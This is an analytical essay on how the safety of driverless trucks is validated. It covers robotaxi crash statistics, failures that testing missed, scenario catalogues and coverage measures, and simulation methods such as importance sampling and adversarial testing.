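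The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, told the Department of Transportation in 2025 that "mostly voluntary" federal reporting leaves the public "in the dark", according to Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025). The association has an interest in protecting its members' jobs. Its description is also too broad, since the named companies must report qualifying crashes, but its criticism is right about mileage and about dangerous events that don't end in a crash. In 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo recalled its software, but a crash database would not have revealed the problem.

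The reports are useful for their intended purpose. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes of Avride's robotaxis in Texas, saying the cars' behaviour might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence", according to *NHTSA Opens Probe into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (Shepardson, 2026). A regulator can recognise a suspicious pattern without a crash rate, but it cannot use the same reports to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers. Another NHTSA presentation, *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), states that "no safety claims are being made".

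### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Robotaxis have driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison with human drivers, at least on injuries. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an early comparison by Waymo researchers, covering 7.14 million miles with no human driver. It improves on raw crash counts because Waymo supplied the mileage, so the researchers could calculate crash rates and compare them with human drivers' rates.

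Waymo's researchers later extended the comparison to 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes in the federal reports with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

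The main objection is that Waymo assessed itself. Lin and colleagues don't consider this disqualifying, since the operator has the most complete data, but they want the methods to be transparent and others to repeat the analysis where possible. The human benchmark most needs checking, because the result depends on how the researchers adjust for unreported crashes and for the difference between quiet suburban streets and downtown.

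Even so, an interval of 87% to 99% is high enough that the benchmark could be substantially wrong and the result would still show a reduction in injuries. This is strong evidence that a system built largely on trained networks can handle the many rare situations in city driving well enough to reduce injuries.

The comparison provides little evidence about deaths. At the 2013 rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even zero deaths would not distinguish a fleet from human drivers. The comparison also doesn't cover freeways, because the miles were on surface streets. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

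### From city cars to highway trucks

Some of Waymo's advantage comes from avoiding crashes at intersections, and interstates have no crossing traffic. The crashes in the federal data also come mostly from low-speed driving. The average speed limit where light vehicles crashed was 30 mph, and the vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the automated driving system engaged. An 80,000-pound truck at 65 mph has 94 times the kinetic energy of a 4,000-pound car at 30 mph.

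At higher speeds, the perception software must recognise obstacles from farther away. With a one-second delay and a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car at 30 mph stops in 26 metres. The loaded truck needs 121 metres on a dry road. Software that reliably recognised a fallen ladder at 60 metres would give the car enough room to stop but not the truck, even if both used the same cameras and the same network.

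Stopping also has different consequences for a truck than for a robotaxi. In rear-end crashes involving light ADS vehicles, another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle 97% of the time. This usually counts in the robotaxi's favour because its software did not drive into anyone, but a system that is hit often may be stopping where other drivers don't expect it to. An unexpected stop on a city street typically results in minor damage, but one by a truck on an interstate could be deadly.

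Robotaxis tow nothing and carry nearly the same weight all day, so their record includes no evidence about jackknifing, high loads or brakes that fade on a long descent. A truck developer has to collect that evidence separately.

Experience with people, traffic cones and emergency vehicles should transfer better. Robotaxis meet pedestrians far more often per mile than highway trucks do, and learning to recognise someone crouching beside a car in a city is useful on the shoulder of a highway. The developer would still have to show that the network works at the distances a truck needs and from its higher sensor positions.

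Only a developer that uses the same software in cars and trucks gets this benefit. Lockridge notes that Aurora designed its system for ride-hailing cars as well as trucks, but Aurora's driverless record comes from freight. Waymo has the strongest record in cars, but it closed its truck programme. Its results show what is possible with this kind of technology, but they are not evidence about the quality of another company's system, even one that also drives passengers around cities, such as Avride's.

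### Failures that testing had missed

Individual robotaxi failures may be more useful to truck developers than fleet-wide averages, because they show what kinds of situations an experienced company's tests miss. In each of the following cases, the developer discovered the weakness on a public road.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Stefan Heck, Nauto's chief executive, told Heavy Duty Trucking that Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over when they met a new situation they could not handle. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here it injured her further. Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change how they respond to such collisions.

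Truck developers face the same problem with larger vehicles. After a collision, a truck with a car wedged under its trailer must not drive to the shoulder, even though stopping there might appear to be the minimal risk condition. The system has to determine what the truck hit and where that object is now, which may be outside its sensors' view.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Readers of those reports would have learned about a collision that a human driver started, but not about the failure that mattered most for the software's design.

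In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes, and Waymo's software predicted its movement wrongly. Waymo had surely trained its networks on pickups and tow trucks, but not well enough to handle this unusual combination. Both cars ran the same software, so the second made the same mistake as the first. A human driver who had just watched the first collision would have been unlikely to repeat it. Waymo corrected the software and then recalled the earlier version.

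The third case is from May 2026, when heavy rain flooded roads in the Southwest. Heck says a Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater and ended up in a creek because Waymo had not programmed its cars to avoid water on the road. He connects the case with a recent recall. His account is second-hand, so he may be wrong about the cause.

Heck uses these cases to argue for more road data, saying "you can only simulate things that you've thought of." The towed pickup supports his argument fairly well, but the flood does not, because Texas drivers are commonly warned about flooded roads and a systematic list of hazards should include them. If his account is right, Waymo needed to test a known danger properly, and driving billions more miles would have been an expensive way to find it.

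The flood is a reason for caution about how truck developers describe their progress. Aurora said in May 2026 that its next software release would validate driverless operation in more severe rain. Driving through rain depends mainly on grip and visibility. Recognising that the road ahead is under water is a separate ability, which requires the system to judge the water's depth from its surface. A truck that has driven safely through many storms may never have had to do this.

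### Disengagements and company milestones

Developers that still use safety drivers often publish data on disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stops driving or a human takes over. California required companies testing there to report disengagements every year, and journalists and analysts used the reports for years to rank developers. Lin and colleagues note that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles never intended the reports for comparing companies. The reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation, and each company chose its own routes and vehicles.

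Suppose one truck developer records a disengagement every 20,000 miles on a straight desert interstate and another records one every 5,000 miles around Dallas at rush hour. The second system may well be better. California has expanded its reporting rules beyond disengagements, which should produce more useful information but makes comparisons with earlier years harder.

Kodiak's statement that its trucks complete the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control is also a disengagement claim. Outsiders need to know how many runs the trucks attempted, in what weather, and on how many the observer intervened, because a truthful report of only the successful runs can be misleading.

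Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators settle on an "evaluation contract" before they look at the data. The contract specifies the outcome to measure, the exposure, the conditions of use and the comparison group. For Aurora, a suitable contract might cover every collision above a fixed damage threshold, whoever caused it, per driverless mile on interstates. It would separate the two generations of trucks and compare each with human-driven tractor-trailers on the same routes in the same weather.

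Aurora could publish most of its side of that comparison now, since its trucks record where they drive and what they hit. The human side is harder to produce, because national statistics don't give a crash rate for tractor-trailers on particular interstates. Carriers that run driverless and human-driven trucks on the same route could supply one if they recorded their human drivers' minor collisions as carefully as Aurora's sensors record those of its trucks.

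## Listing the situations a truck may meet

Developers who rely on road miles to validate a truck have to wait for dangerous situations to arise. They can save time by listing the situations a truck may meet and testing it in each one. However, passing all these tests is little evidence that the truck is safe if the list omits the situations that would cause crashes.

### From a description to a test

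Engineers usually describe scenarios at the three levels of detail set out in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). A functional scenario uses ordinary words from an agreed vocabulary, such as "a car cuts in ahead of the truck". A logical scenario turns those words into parameters with ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 60 metres and a car speed of 45 to 75 mph. It can also include how often each value occurs and conditions that link the parameters, such as requiring an overtaking vehicle to be faster than the one it overtakes. A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter.

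Suppose the truck is travelling at 65 mph and a car cuts in 18 metres ahead at 58 mph. If neither changes speed, they collide in just under six seconds. To turn this into a test, engineers also have to specify how the truck should respond. It should probably ease off and let the gap grow, because hard braking could endanger the traffic behind.

One logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, since its ranges are continuous. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work showing that testing evenly spaced values from each range can miss cases more critical than any of those tested. Testing such a grid also takes a lot of computing.

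### Where the scenarios come from

Recorded driving supplies realistic scenarios, but mostly common ones. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, used software to extract more than 200,000 scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways. In about 43% of them, one vehicle followed another at a steady speed. Only 819, or 0.3%, showed a vehicle merging into an occupied lane.

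Crash databases contain more of the dangerous situations. Aurora turns events its trucks have met into simulations and varies the rare ones. For events its trucks have never met, it generates thousands of variations from a list of crash types that NHTSA published in *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research* (2007). The list has 37 scenarios and covers about 5.9 million police-reported crashes. Each crash involved at least one light vehicle, so the list includes a truck hitting a car but not a truck rolling over on its own or hitting another truck. *Heavy Truck Pre-Crash Scenarios for Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications* (Toma, Swanson and colleagues, 2014) covers heavy trucks separately, and a truck developer could use both.

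Even a good list of crash types leaves some crashes out. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) found that nine groups of scenarios accounted for 94% of fatal light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 6% amounted to nearly 1,600 fatal crashes a year.

Aurora also studied fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora says its simulations show that the system would have prevented all 29. This is useful evidence about mistakes that humans make. But even if the 29 were a random sample of such crashes, a system that failed to prevent one in ten would still have about a 5% chance of preventing them all. The study also can't reveal crashes that the system might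 cause but a human driver never would.

Those crashes may happen in ordinary traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes were not preceded by unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour. It concludes that developers should test basic driving as well as rare cases. That is sensible, but the figure doesn't show that rare cases matter less. If unusual conditions made up 1% of miles driven and 10% of crashes, they would be 11 times as dangerous per mile as ordinary ones.

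Hazard analysis and expert judgement can add situations that nobody has recorded. In a German project on a driverless vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder, engineers examined every combination of their scenario elements together with possible system failures. This method is thorough, but it covers only the elements and failures the experts chose to include. Menzel and colleagues consider it impossible to write a complete set of requirements for highly automated vehicles.

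### ISO 34502

*Road vehicles* (ISO 34502, 2022) describes how to use scenarios to evaluate a driving system's safety on limited-access highways. The developer sets safety objectives, defines the range of scenarios to consider and identifies the critical ones. The developer then selects concrete tests, assigns each to a suitable platform, such as simulation or a test track, and evaluates the results. If the system misses an objective, the developer revises the system and starts again.

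An objective can be a maximum rate, such as less than one wrongly perceived object in a stated number of hours, or a comparison, such as avoiding every accident that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. The comparison gives each test a clear pass mark, but the mark may be too low. If a stopped car came into view 150 metres ahead on a dry road, a human truck driver at 65 mph with a three-second delay would hit it. An ADS with a one-second delay could stop, but it would still meet the objective if it hit the car.

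ISO defines a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor, meaning something that makes harm more likely or more severe. Its standard groups these scenarios by whether they concern perception, traffic or control of the vehicle. Examples might be glare, a car cutting in and a slippery road. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which led the work, claims in *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) that this method derives scenarios "without omission".

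The standard's text does not support such a broad claim. Its scenario analysis covers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but not whether a machine-learning algorithm can correctly classify what the sensor detects. ISO leaves such weaknesses to a separate analysis of each system under ISO 21448. A regulator could therefore apply the same catalogue to trucks from several developers. But a developer could test stopped trailers at every distance and speed and still not know that its network misclassifies a trailer as open road when its doors show a landscape photograph.

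### The four areas of SOTIF

The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely. Aurora gives an example of each combination.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a disabled vehicle on the shoulder | Area 2: icy roads |
| Unknown | Area 4: a helicopter landing on the highway | Area 3: an oversized load that the developer never considered |

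Some situations are routine, such as the disabled vehicles that Aurora's trucks pass every day. Others are hazardous but not yet known (area 3). The goal is to discover these, which moves them to area 2 (known and hazardous), and then to find a countermeasure that moves them to area 1 (known and not hazardous). A countermeasure can change the system or restrict where it drives, as Aurora does by keeping its trucks off icy roads.

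The helicopter could belong to either area 3 or area 4 until someone tests something similar. Aurora has not trained its software to recognise aircraft, but expects it to track the helicopter as a generic object and steer around it.

Nobody knows how large area 3 is, so progress is hard to measure. If engineers discover 100 new unsafe scenarios in a year, they may have found most of what was missing, or the area may be much larger than they thought. Retraining a network can also move scenarios out of area 1.

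Some known situations are so rare that developers have to stage them. Aurora sorted the pedestrians its trucks had encountered by posture and position on the road. The trucks had not encountered anyone lying in the lane on public roads, so the company collected data on test tracks with people lying along the lane, across it and diagonally.

A situation the trucks had never met could still be common enough to matter. Suppose they had driven three million miles by then without finding someone lying in their lane. By the formula used earlier for fatal crashes, such encounters could still happen as often as once per million miles. At that rate, 200 trucks driving 45 million miles a year between them would have about 45 such encounters a year.

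Track tests give the network examples it would otherwise lack, and engineers can repeat them exactly. But tests on the same asphalt with the same few outfits could teach the network a shortcut, like the orange shirts in Koopman's example. A convincing test would use clothing, lighting and road surfaces not in the training data.

### What coverage measures leave out

Developers use several measures to show how much a catalogue covers. The simplest checks the catalogue against the operational design domain (ODD). De Gelder and colleagues first list the relevant categories of scenario, such as "cut-in", and tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". They then count the examples N of each combination, up to a required number n:

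coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of categories × number of tags)

The motorway recordings contained at least 12 examples of each of the 180 combinations of ten categories and 18 tags, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. But the tags described only the type, position, speed and movement of vehicles, so the recordings could score 100% without containing any bad weather, darkness, debris or pedestrians. De Gelder and colleagues note that a real application would need many more categories and tags.

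A single score can also hide a serious gap in coverage. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates methods of generating scenarios on six equally weighted aspects of ODD coverage, each scored from 0.1 to 1. One aspect is the presence of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. A method that scored 0.1 on this aspect and 1 on the other five would still average 0.85.

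Parameter coverage measures how much of the range of possible conditions engineers have checked. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) treats the parameters as dimensions of a space and divides the verified volume by the total volume. Suppose a truck fails only when grip, following distance, load height and glare are all in the worst fifth of their ranges. Those cases make up 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the volume, so engineers could verify 99.8% of the space and miss every failure. The ratio also gives common and rare cases the same weight, and it omits any parameter that nobody thought of.

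Another measure counts combinations of parameter values. Ten parameters with ten values each give ten billion combinations, which would take 317 years to test at one per second. Covering every pair of values from any two parameters takes far fewer tests, because there are only 4,500 such pairs (45 pairs of parameters with 100 pairs of values each) and every test covers 45 of them.

At least 100 tests are necessary, because any two parameters have 100 pairs of values. A simple construction uses 121. It temporarily gives each parameter an eleventh value, numbers the values 0 to 10, and includes one test for every choice of two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 10. In each test, the value of parameter i is the remainder when a + ib is divided by 11. Because 11 is prime, every pair of values for any two parameters appears in exactly one test. Engineers can then replace the eleventh value with any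 of the original ten.

This saves many tests, but many truck hazards require three conditions at once, such as a wet road, a high load and a sudden obstacle. Ten parameters have 120,000 combinations of three values, and 121 tests can cover at most 12% of them. An extension of the same construction covers them all in 1,331 tests, but those tests could still miss a failure that requires four conditions. Menzel and colleagues observe that such methods generate tests systematically but don't show how much coverage is enough.

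Researchers can also compare a catalogue with recorded driving to see how much of the driving it covers. De Gelder and colleagues' ten categories covered about 75% of the moments in the motorway data. In the rest, there was no other vehicle or none that fitted a category, and adding "no vehicle ahead" would have raised coverage to 100%. They point out that the two categories "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would also cover every moment but say almost nothing about what happened.

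They therefore also measured the share of surrounding vehicles that had a main role in some scenario. This share fell substantially when they included vehicles behind, because a vehicle behind had a main role throughout in only one category. A truck developer would need more categories of this kind, since the traffic behind determines how dangerous it is to brake. The researchers assumed that each vehicle had a view of only 100 metres, but a loaded truck at 65 mph needs 121 metres to stop on a dry road. A truck catalogue therefore has to include more distant events than these scenarios covered.

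### Estimating what is missing

All these measures compare the catalogue with something already known. Statisticians can also estimate how often the next event will be of a type nobody has seen, a probability they call the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their estimate is

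missing mass ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose a fleet records 2,000 unusual events and engineers sort them into types, 40 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is 40/2,000, or 2%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 2,000 events at random. There is a 2% chance that none of the remaining 1,999 events share its type, and comparing one event with 1,999 others is almost the same as comparing the next event with all 2,000.

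The estimate can be quite uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error in the worst case is about 0.61/n for n events. With 2,000 events, that is a typical error of about 1.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate itself. The error is often smaller, but the developer can't be sure of that without knowing more about the distribution of events.

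The 2% estimate also doesn't account for severity, and would be the same whether the new types were harmless roadside objects or people lying in the lane. If a truck met an unusual event every 1,000 miles, 2% would mean one of a new type every 50,000 miles, or about 1,260 in the 63 million miles that human-driven trucks average between fatal crashes. If one in 1,260 of these led to a fatal crash, new types alone would give the fleet the same fatal crash rate as human-driven trucks.

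*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that counts only new kinds of failure. It was designed for AI systems such as coding agents and tested on records of those systems' work. A developer can check the estimate's upper limit after every test and stop testing when it is low enough, without invalidating the statistical guarantee. A truck developer could count only failures that would kill someone, but showing that these are no more frequent than the human benchmark would again take 190 million miles.

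The estimate also depends on how engineers define a type. If they group a ladder, a mattress and a tyre carcass as "debris", few types will appear only once and the missing mass will look small. If they treat every object and position as different, almost every event will be new. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not address it. This is better than grouping events by name, but the developer has to judge correctly what each fix covers.

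The observations also have to resemble future driving and be independent of each other. Two thousand events from fair weather between Dallas and Houston may be a poor guide to dust storms near Phoenix. If five trucks pass the same strange accident, it appears five times in the data and no longer counts as a type seen once, so the estimate falls even though the fleet has seen only one such accident. Li and colleagues' method can correct for some differences between testing and use, but only if the developer knows how the two differ.

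A trained network may need more than one example of a type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types seen fewer than a chosen number of times. Suppose that, besides the 40 types seen once, 30 appeared twice and 25 three times. The estimated chance that the next event is of a type seen fewer than three times is (40 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 25)/2,000, or nearly 9%, more than four times the original estimate.

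### Does a highway route shorten the list?

Truck developers can argue that their problem is smaller because the trucks drive on a few known highways. Interstates have no crossing traffic or traffic lights on the main carriageway, and vehicles normally travel in one direction. Engineers can also map every ramp and bridge in advance. Has (2026) claims in the abstract for a conference talk, *Scalable V&V frameworks for Level 4 autonomous trucking*, that the engineering effort the truck developer PlusAI needs for each new commercial route "converges toward zero".

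The argument works well for ordinary traffic, because vehicles can follow, overtake, merge or cut in on any highway, and a catalogue can vary their speeds and distances systematically. It works less well for events that break the highway's normal rules. Aurora's list of skills its system needs includes handling construction, debris, emergency vehicles and vulnerable road users.

Debris can be anything that falls off a vehicle, and limiting the route does not limit what people carry. The truck has only a few responses, such as braking, changing lanes or driving over the object, but it has to choose the right one. It can safely drive over an empty cardboard box but not an engine block, and swerving around the box could cause a crash.

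A fixed route helps more with work zones. When one of Aurora's trucks finds a closed lane, the company can update its map and share the change with its other trucks. The first truck still has to manage without the update, and workers may move the cones again an hour later. A catalogue can include many layouts, but it must also include incomplete ones, because a learned planner in *Fail2Drive* failed when the cones were missing.

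Trucks rarely meet pedestrians on interstates, but those they do meet may be changing a wheel, running from a crash or lying injured, so these encounters are unusually difficult.

Wrong-way drivers are easy to describe with parameters such as speed, lane and distance, but it is harder to decide what the truck should do. On a dry road, a loaded truck at 65 mph could stop in just over seven seconds, including a one-second delay. A wrong-way car at the same speed would travel about 210 metres in that time and could still hit the stationary truck, so a test that only required the truck to stop would not show that it could avoid a crash. Changing lanes might be worse than stopping if the other driver moved the same way.

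Emergency scenes can combine all these problems, with vehicles parked at odd angles, debris, people on the road and an officer directing traffic across the lane markings. Eight such elements, each either present or absent, would give 256 combinations, not counting differences in their positions.

A narrow route therefore shortens the list of road layouts and ordinary manoeuvres much more than the list of objects and emergencies. To handle objects and emergencies, developers need abilities that work even when a case hasn't been listed, such as Aurora's tracking of generic objects. A developer could test this tracking by keeping some kinds of object out of the training data and placing them in front of the truck on a track. If the truck avoided most of them, this would be better evidence about unfamiliar debris than another thousand tests with the same ladder. It would not show that the truck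 can interpret an officer's hand signals or recognise floodwater, because neither is an object to steer around.

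## Simulation and the search for rare failures

Aurora says it drives the vast majority of its miles in simulation, and its *Virtual testing* reports millions of tests a day. That number means little by itself, because different kinds of simulation test different parts of the driving system.

### What each kind of simulation tests

Log replay feeds recorded sensor data to new software. If a truck once encountered debris in its lane, Aurora's specialists label the object and its speed, and engineers can check whether each new version of the perception software detects it. The data are real, but the recording cannot respond to the software's decisions, so if the new version would have braked earlier, the debris still approaches at the old speed. Aurora's "road-based" tests have the same limit. They compare the planner's choice with what an expert driver did in the same place, so they cannot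 show whether the truck would recover from its own small errors.

Engineers write synthetic scenarios themselves and usually give the planner the position of every object. In closed-loop traffic simulation, the other vehicles also react to the truck, so engineers can see whether a hesitant merge leads a car to cut in. Neither kind of simulation normally tests whether the truck would have detected the other vehicles.

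Sensor simulation generates artificial camera images and lidar returns, so the software has to perceive the scene before it can plan. Waabi says its simulator, Waabi World, tests the entire software stack this way. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the simulator also imitates the delays of the truck's onboard computer. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a hybrid method in which a real truck, with real brakes and tyres, drives on a test track while software inserts simulated pedestrians and other road users into its sensor data.

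| Type | What the software receives | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recorded sensor data | Perception |
| Synthetic scenario | Object positions set by engineers | Planning |
| Closed-loop traffic simulation | Positions of simulated road users that react | Prediction and planning over time |
| Sensor simulation | Artificial camera, lidar and radar data | The whole software stack |

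Aurora's *Stories from the road* says the company uses simulated sensor data to create variations of real encounters. But in its 2025 safety report, Aurora said most of its perception tests came from real recordings and that it was still developing highly realistic sensor simulation for uncommon, high-risk situations. Aurora therefore probably has the least evidence about how well its system perceives objects its trucks have never recorded.

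### Why random simulation is too slow

The obvious way to measure a failure rate is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, then n runs produce about np failures, and the relative error is about 1/√(np), as it is for crashes on the road. An error of 10% requires 100 failures, so

n = 100/p

For a failure probability of one in 100 million, that is ten billion runs. This probability is the right scale for trucks. If each run covered one mile, a truck that matched the human benchmark would average 1.58 fatal crashes per 100 million runs. At three million runs a day, ten billion would take about nine years, and the developer would have changed the software many times by then.

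Almost all of those runs would be uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent, then corrects for the increase. If a driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 opportunities, and the simulator makes this happen half the time, each resulting crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

To derive the general rule, let x be one complete run, including everything the other road users do. Let P(x) be its probability in real traffic, and let F(x) be 1 if the truck crashes and 0 if it does not. The crash probability is

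p = Σ P(x) F(x)

Engineers choose another distribution, q, in which crashes are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

The right-hand side is the average of F(x) × P(x)/q(x) over runs drawn from q. Engineers can estimate this average by drawing n runs from q, giving each crash the weight P(x)/q(x), adding up the weights and dividing by n.

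Suppose the true probability of a crash is one in 100 million and q raises it to one in ten, making every crash more likely by the same factor. Each crash then has a weight of one in ten million. Estimating the true probability with an error of 10% takes 900 runs instead of ten billion, and about 90 of those 900 runs would contain a crash.

### How a bad choice of q hides failures

The saving in runs depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. Suppose the same truck also fails to recognise one kind of trailer, which causes nine crashes per 100 million runs in real traffic. The engineers designed q around cars cutting in, so it produces the trailer crash only once in a billion runs, and their 900 runs will almost certainly not include one. They will report one crash per 100 million runs with an apparent error of 10%, although the true rate is ten times as high.

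The trailer crash would appear in about one in a million such experiments. It would have a weight of 90 and raise the estimate to one crash in every ten runs. The method is still statistically unbiased because these rare estimates, which are far too high, balance the low ones on average, but a developer who runs the experiment once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

Drawing a tenth of the runs from ordinary traffic would cap each crash's weight at ten. This would prevent absurd estimates, but the trailer crash would still turn up only about once in 100 million runs.

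Liu and colleagues' method has a version of this weakness. For each manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle could make, their simulator multiplies the chance that a real driver would make it by the chance that it would cause a crash. It then makes the most threatening vehicle more likely to choose dangerous manoeuvres, while the other vehicles behave naturally. But the tested system is a black box, so the simulator estimates the chance of a crash from a model of a human driver. A network might respond wrongly to a movement that any human would handle easily, such as a car drifting slightly within its lane, and the simulator would not produce that movement more often.

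### Teaching other drivers to be dangerous

Adversarial search looks for weaknesses that engineers can fix, but it doesn't measure how often failures occur. A program runs a scenario, checks how close the truck came to a collision, changes the speeds and distances to bring the next run closer to one, and repeats. If it finds 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, that doesn't mean the truck crashes 5% of the time, because the program selects for scenarios that are likely to cause crashes.

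Reinforcement learning can also train a network to act as the dangerous driver. The network tries actions and receives a reward when they achieve its goal. Most moments in traffic have no effect on whether a crash happens, so the network learns very slowly. Feng and colleagues introduced dense reinforcement learning in *Nature* in 2023 to solve this problem. Their method removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. The trained drivers then supply the distribution q, and importance sampling turns the crashes they cause into an estimated crash rate.

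The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) says the method can cut the miles needed by 99.99% and the time and cost by a factor of one thousand. If the reduction in miles applied to trucks, the 190 million miles needed to match the human benchmark would fall to 19,000.

It would apply only if the crashes arise from what other road users do, since that is what the trained drivers change. The model of ordinary traffic also has to be right. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be about half the true one, however many runs the engineers add.

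### The Behavioral Safety Assessment

Liu and colleagues designed the Behavioral Safety Assessment, a two-part test, so that outside assessors could run it without access to a system's inner workings. The first part resembles a driving test. For each of 14 skills, the researchers generated between 33 and 99 cases and graded most by how hard the vehicle would have to brake compared with human drivers. They left out trivial cases and those in which a collision was unavoidable. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill.

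The second part places the vehicle in continuous traffic and uses importance sampling to estimate its crash rate. Like real drivers, the simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle.

Liu and colleagues tried both parts on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on simulated city streets with a 30 mph limit in daylight and good weather. The system passed the tests for six of the 14 skills. It hit a person crossing outside a crosswalk in 79% of the runs, and an oncoming vehicle that strayed into its lane in 71%. Over about 3,500 laps of a test route in continuous traffic, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

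Some passing results would also worry a truck developer. Autoware never hit a car that cut in, but it overreacted in 81% of the runs. An 80,000-pound truck that did this on a highway would endanger the traffic behind it. The assessment records excessive caution separately, so it is more informative than a count of collisions.

A system that crashes this often is an easy case for a method meant to measure rare crashes. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, about 32,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would have been enough to measure the rate to within 20%. The result shows that the procedure can be carried out, but it is weak evidence that it can distinguish a truck slightly safer than a human driver from one slightly more dangerous. The researchers also gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so they did not test perception.

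They tested a commercial system, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, in only ten cases. The Tesla, travelling at about 20 mph, faced a dummy car turning left across its path in five cases and a dummy child crossing the road in the other five. It passed all ten. Even if the cases were a random sample, a system that failed a quarter of the time would have more than a 5% chance of passing them all.

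### Collisions the truck should have avoided

An adversarial driver can always cause a collision by swerving into the truck at the last moment. Engineers learn nothing about the software from a crash that no truck driver could have avoided, and many such crashes can make the useful ones hard to find.

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Xiao, Yan and colleagues replay each collision to check whether the tested system was responsible. The adversary makes exactly the same movements, but a model of a "careful and competent" driver controls the tested vehicle's speed. The model is based on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping. If it avoids the collision, the tested system was responsible.

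By this standard, the tested system was responsible for 88.7% of the collisions the generator produced, compared with 7.3% to 44.8% for three other generators. The result depends partly on the model of the careful driver. Two alternative models gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and the system was responsible under all three models in 73.8% of the collisions. The generator also worked on recordings of Chinese highway traffic without retraining, though the share fell to 76.4%.

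These percentages measure how useful the collisions are as tests, not how safe any system is. The careful driver can only brake, so the method may count a collision as unavoidable when the system should have changed lanes. The method uses one adversary at a time and includes no pedestrians.

A truck version would also need a careful driver with a truck's brakes. At 65 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay stops in 89 metres, while a loaded truck needs 121 metres on a dry road. If a stopped car came into view 100 metres ahead, a comparison with the car would hold the truck's software responsible for failing to brake in time, even though no truck could have stopped in time at that speed. The software's mistake might instead have been to drive too fast for the distance it could see.

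### How to check a simulator

A simulator is realistic enough for validation if the driving system behaves in it as it would on the road. Looking real to a person is not enough, and neither is matching totals. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) gives the example of a truck that brakes hard equally often in simulation and on the road, but because it falsely detects pedestrians in simulation and pieces of tyre on the road. Engineers who fixed the false pedestrian detections would still have a truck that brakes for pieces of tyre that aren't there.

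Liu and colleagues compared their simulated traffic with five years of Michigan crash data. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and real ones 3.00 times. The method adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes resemble the real statistics, so some agreement is expected. Crash data from a city not used in the adjustment would provide a better check.

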